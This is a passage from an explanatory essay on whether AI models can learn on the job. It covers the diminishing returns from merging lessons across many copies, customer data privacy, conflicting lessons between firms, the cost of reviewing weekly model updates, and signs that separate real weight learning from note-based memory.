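| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | About 2 |

By this measure, the millionth copy adds about 9,000 times less than the thousandth. But every copy benefits from each lesson, and by then there are 1,000 times as many copies, so the total benefit falls about ninefold. If each copy does 1,000 tasks a month, the thousandth copy's lessons prevent about 18 mistakes a month across all the copies, and the millionth copy's prevent about two.

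The later improvement could also matter more to employers. If a job requires getting 20 tasks in a row right, a 5.5% error rate gives a 32% chance of success, and a 0.6% error rate gives an 89% chance. A rival with a tenth as many copies would make about twice as many mistakes, which is a disadvantage but hardly decisive if its model is cheaper.

The curve describes copies doing similar work. If a million copies were spread evenly over 500 occupations, each would have only 2,000, and at that number another copy still adds a fair amount. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument against a runaway lead in consulting than against rapid improvement across the whole economy.

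### Confidential data, conflicting lessons and constant checks

Most of the benefit of merging depends on customers letting a provider use what its model learns from them. If a shared model learned from one builder's bids, a competitor might be able to estimate those bids by asking the model the right questions. Forethought notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

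Forethought proposes that the AI company either buy the data for more than the firm expects to earn from keeping it, or train a version of the model that only this firm can use. The second offer is easier to believe, and small add-ons to the model are well suited to it, but it gives up most of the pooling of data across firms. Forethought also argues that once one firm in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will struggle to hold out. That may well be true, but they could still insist on private versions.

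Some lessons also contradict each other. Suppose 600 firms charge fuel to the building job and 400 charge it to overheads. A merged model that followed the majority would be wrong at the other 400. The provider would do better to merge only the lessons that hold everywhere and keep each firm's habits in that firm's add-on or notes. The model would then need to tell a general rule from a local habit, which is hard when it has seen only one firm.

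Checking updated models could become the biggest continuing cost. A provider that updated a separate add-on for each of 10,000 customers every week would produce 520,000 changed models a year. If one update in 1,000 did harm that automatic tests missed, customers would receive 520 faulty bookkeeping models a year. The provider could restore the original model by removing the add-on, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

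Researchers who let a model edit its own weights want a person to approve every changed version, according to The Rio Times. Three smaller versions of that model either made no edit or broke themselves. At ten minutes per weekly update, approval would take about nine hours a year for each customer. That workload is manageable, but ten minutes is too short to find a subtle change in how a model handles payroll. A provider might reasonably let a model's notes change daily but its weights only monthly, which would slow learning without preventing it.

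### Signs of a real advance

Companies can easily give a memory feature a more ambitious name. Patel mentions a "dreaming" feature in leaked source code for Claude Code, which he guessed would mostly write text files for the model to read later. He uses the same word for a method in which a model builds practice environments based on one user's work, trains in them and changes its weights. The following signs would help to tell the two apart:

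- **The skill survives without the notes.** If someone deletes the saved notes and history, a model with useful changes to its weights still does better than a fresh copy. A memory feature goes back to the beginning.
- **Improvements accumulate.** The same release does better in its sixth month than in its third, on work of equal difficulty.
- **A few corrections are enough.** After two or three, the model handles related cases that nobody mentioned, at a speed close to that of a new employee given the same feedback.
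- **Customers' models learn different things.** Cursor's Tab learns one skill from everyone. A bookkeeper that learned on the job would follow different habits at two building firms and remain equally good at accounting.
- **The price stays close to that of an ordinary model.** A demonstration for one wealthy customer would not show that a provider could do the same for thousands.

A system that relies on notes could lose what it learned when the notes are deleted and still transform many jobs, so steady improvement at an acceptable price matters more than where a model stores its lessons. Customers' choices when a stronger version comes out would be especially informative. If a firm kept a model that had spent a year on its accounts instead of upgrading, the model had probably learned something valuable that the provider could not easily move to the new one. A firm that relied on notes could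 give them to the new version.
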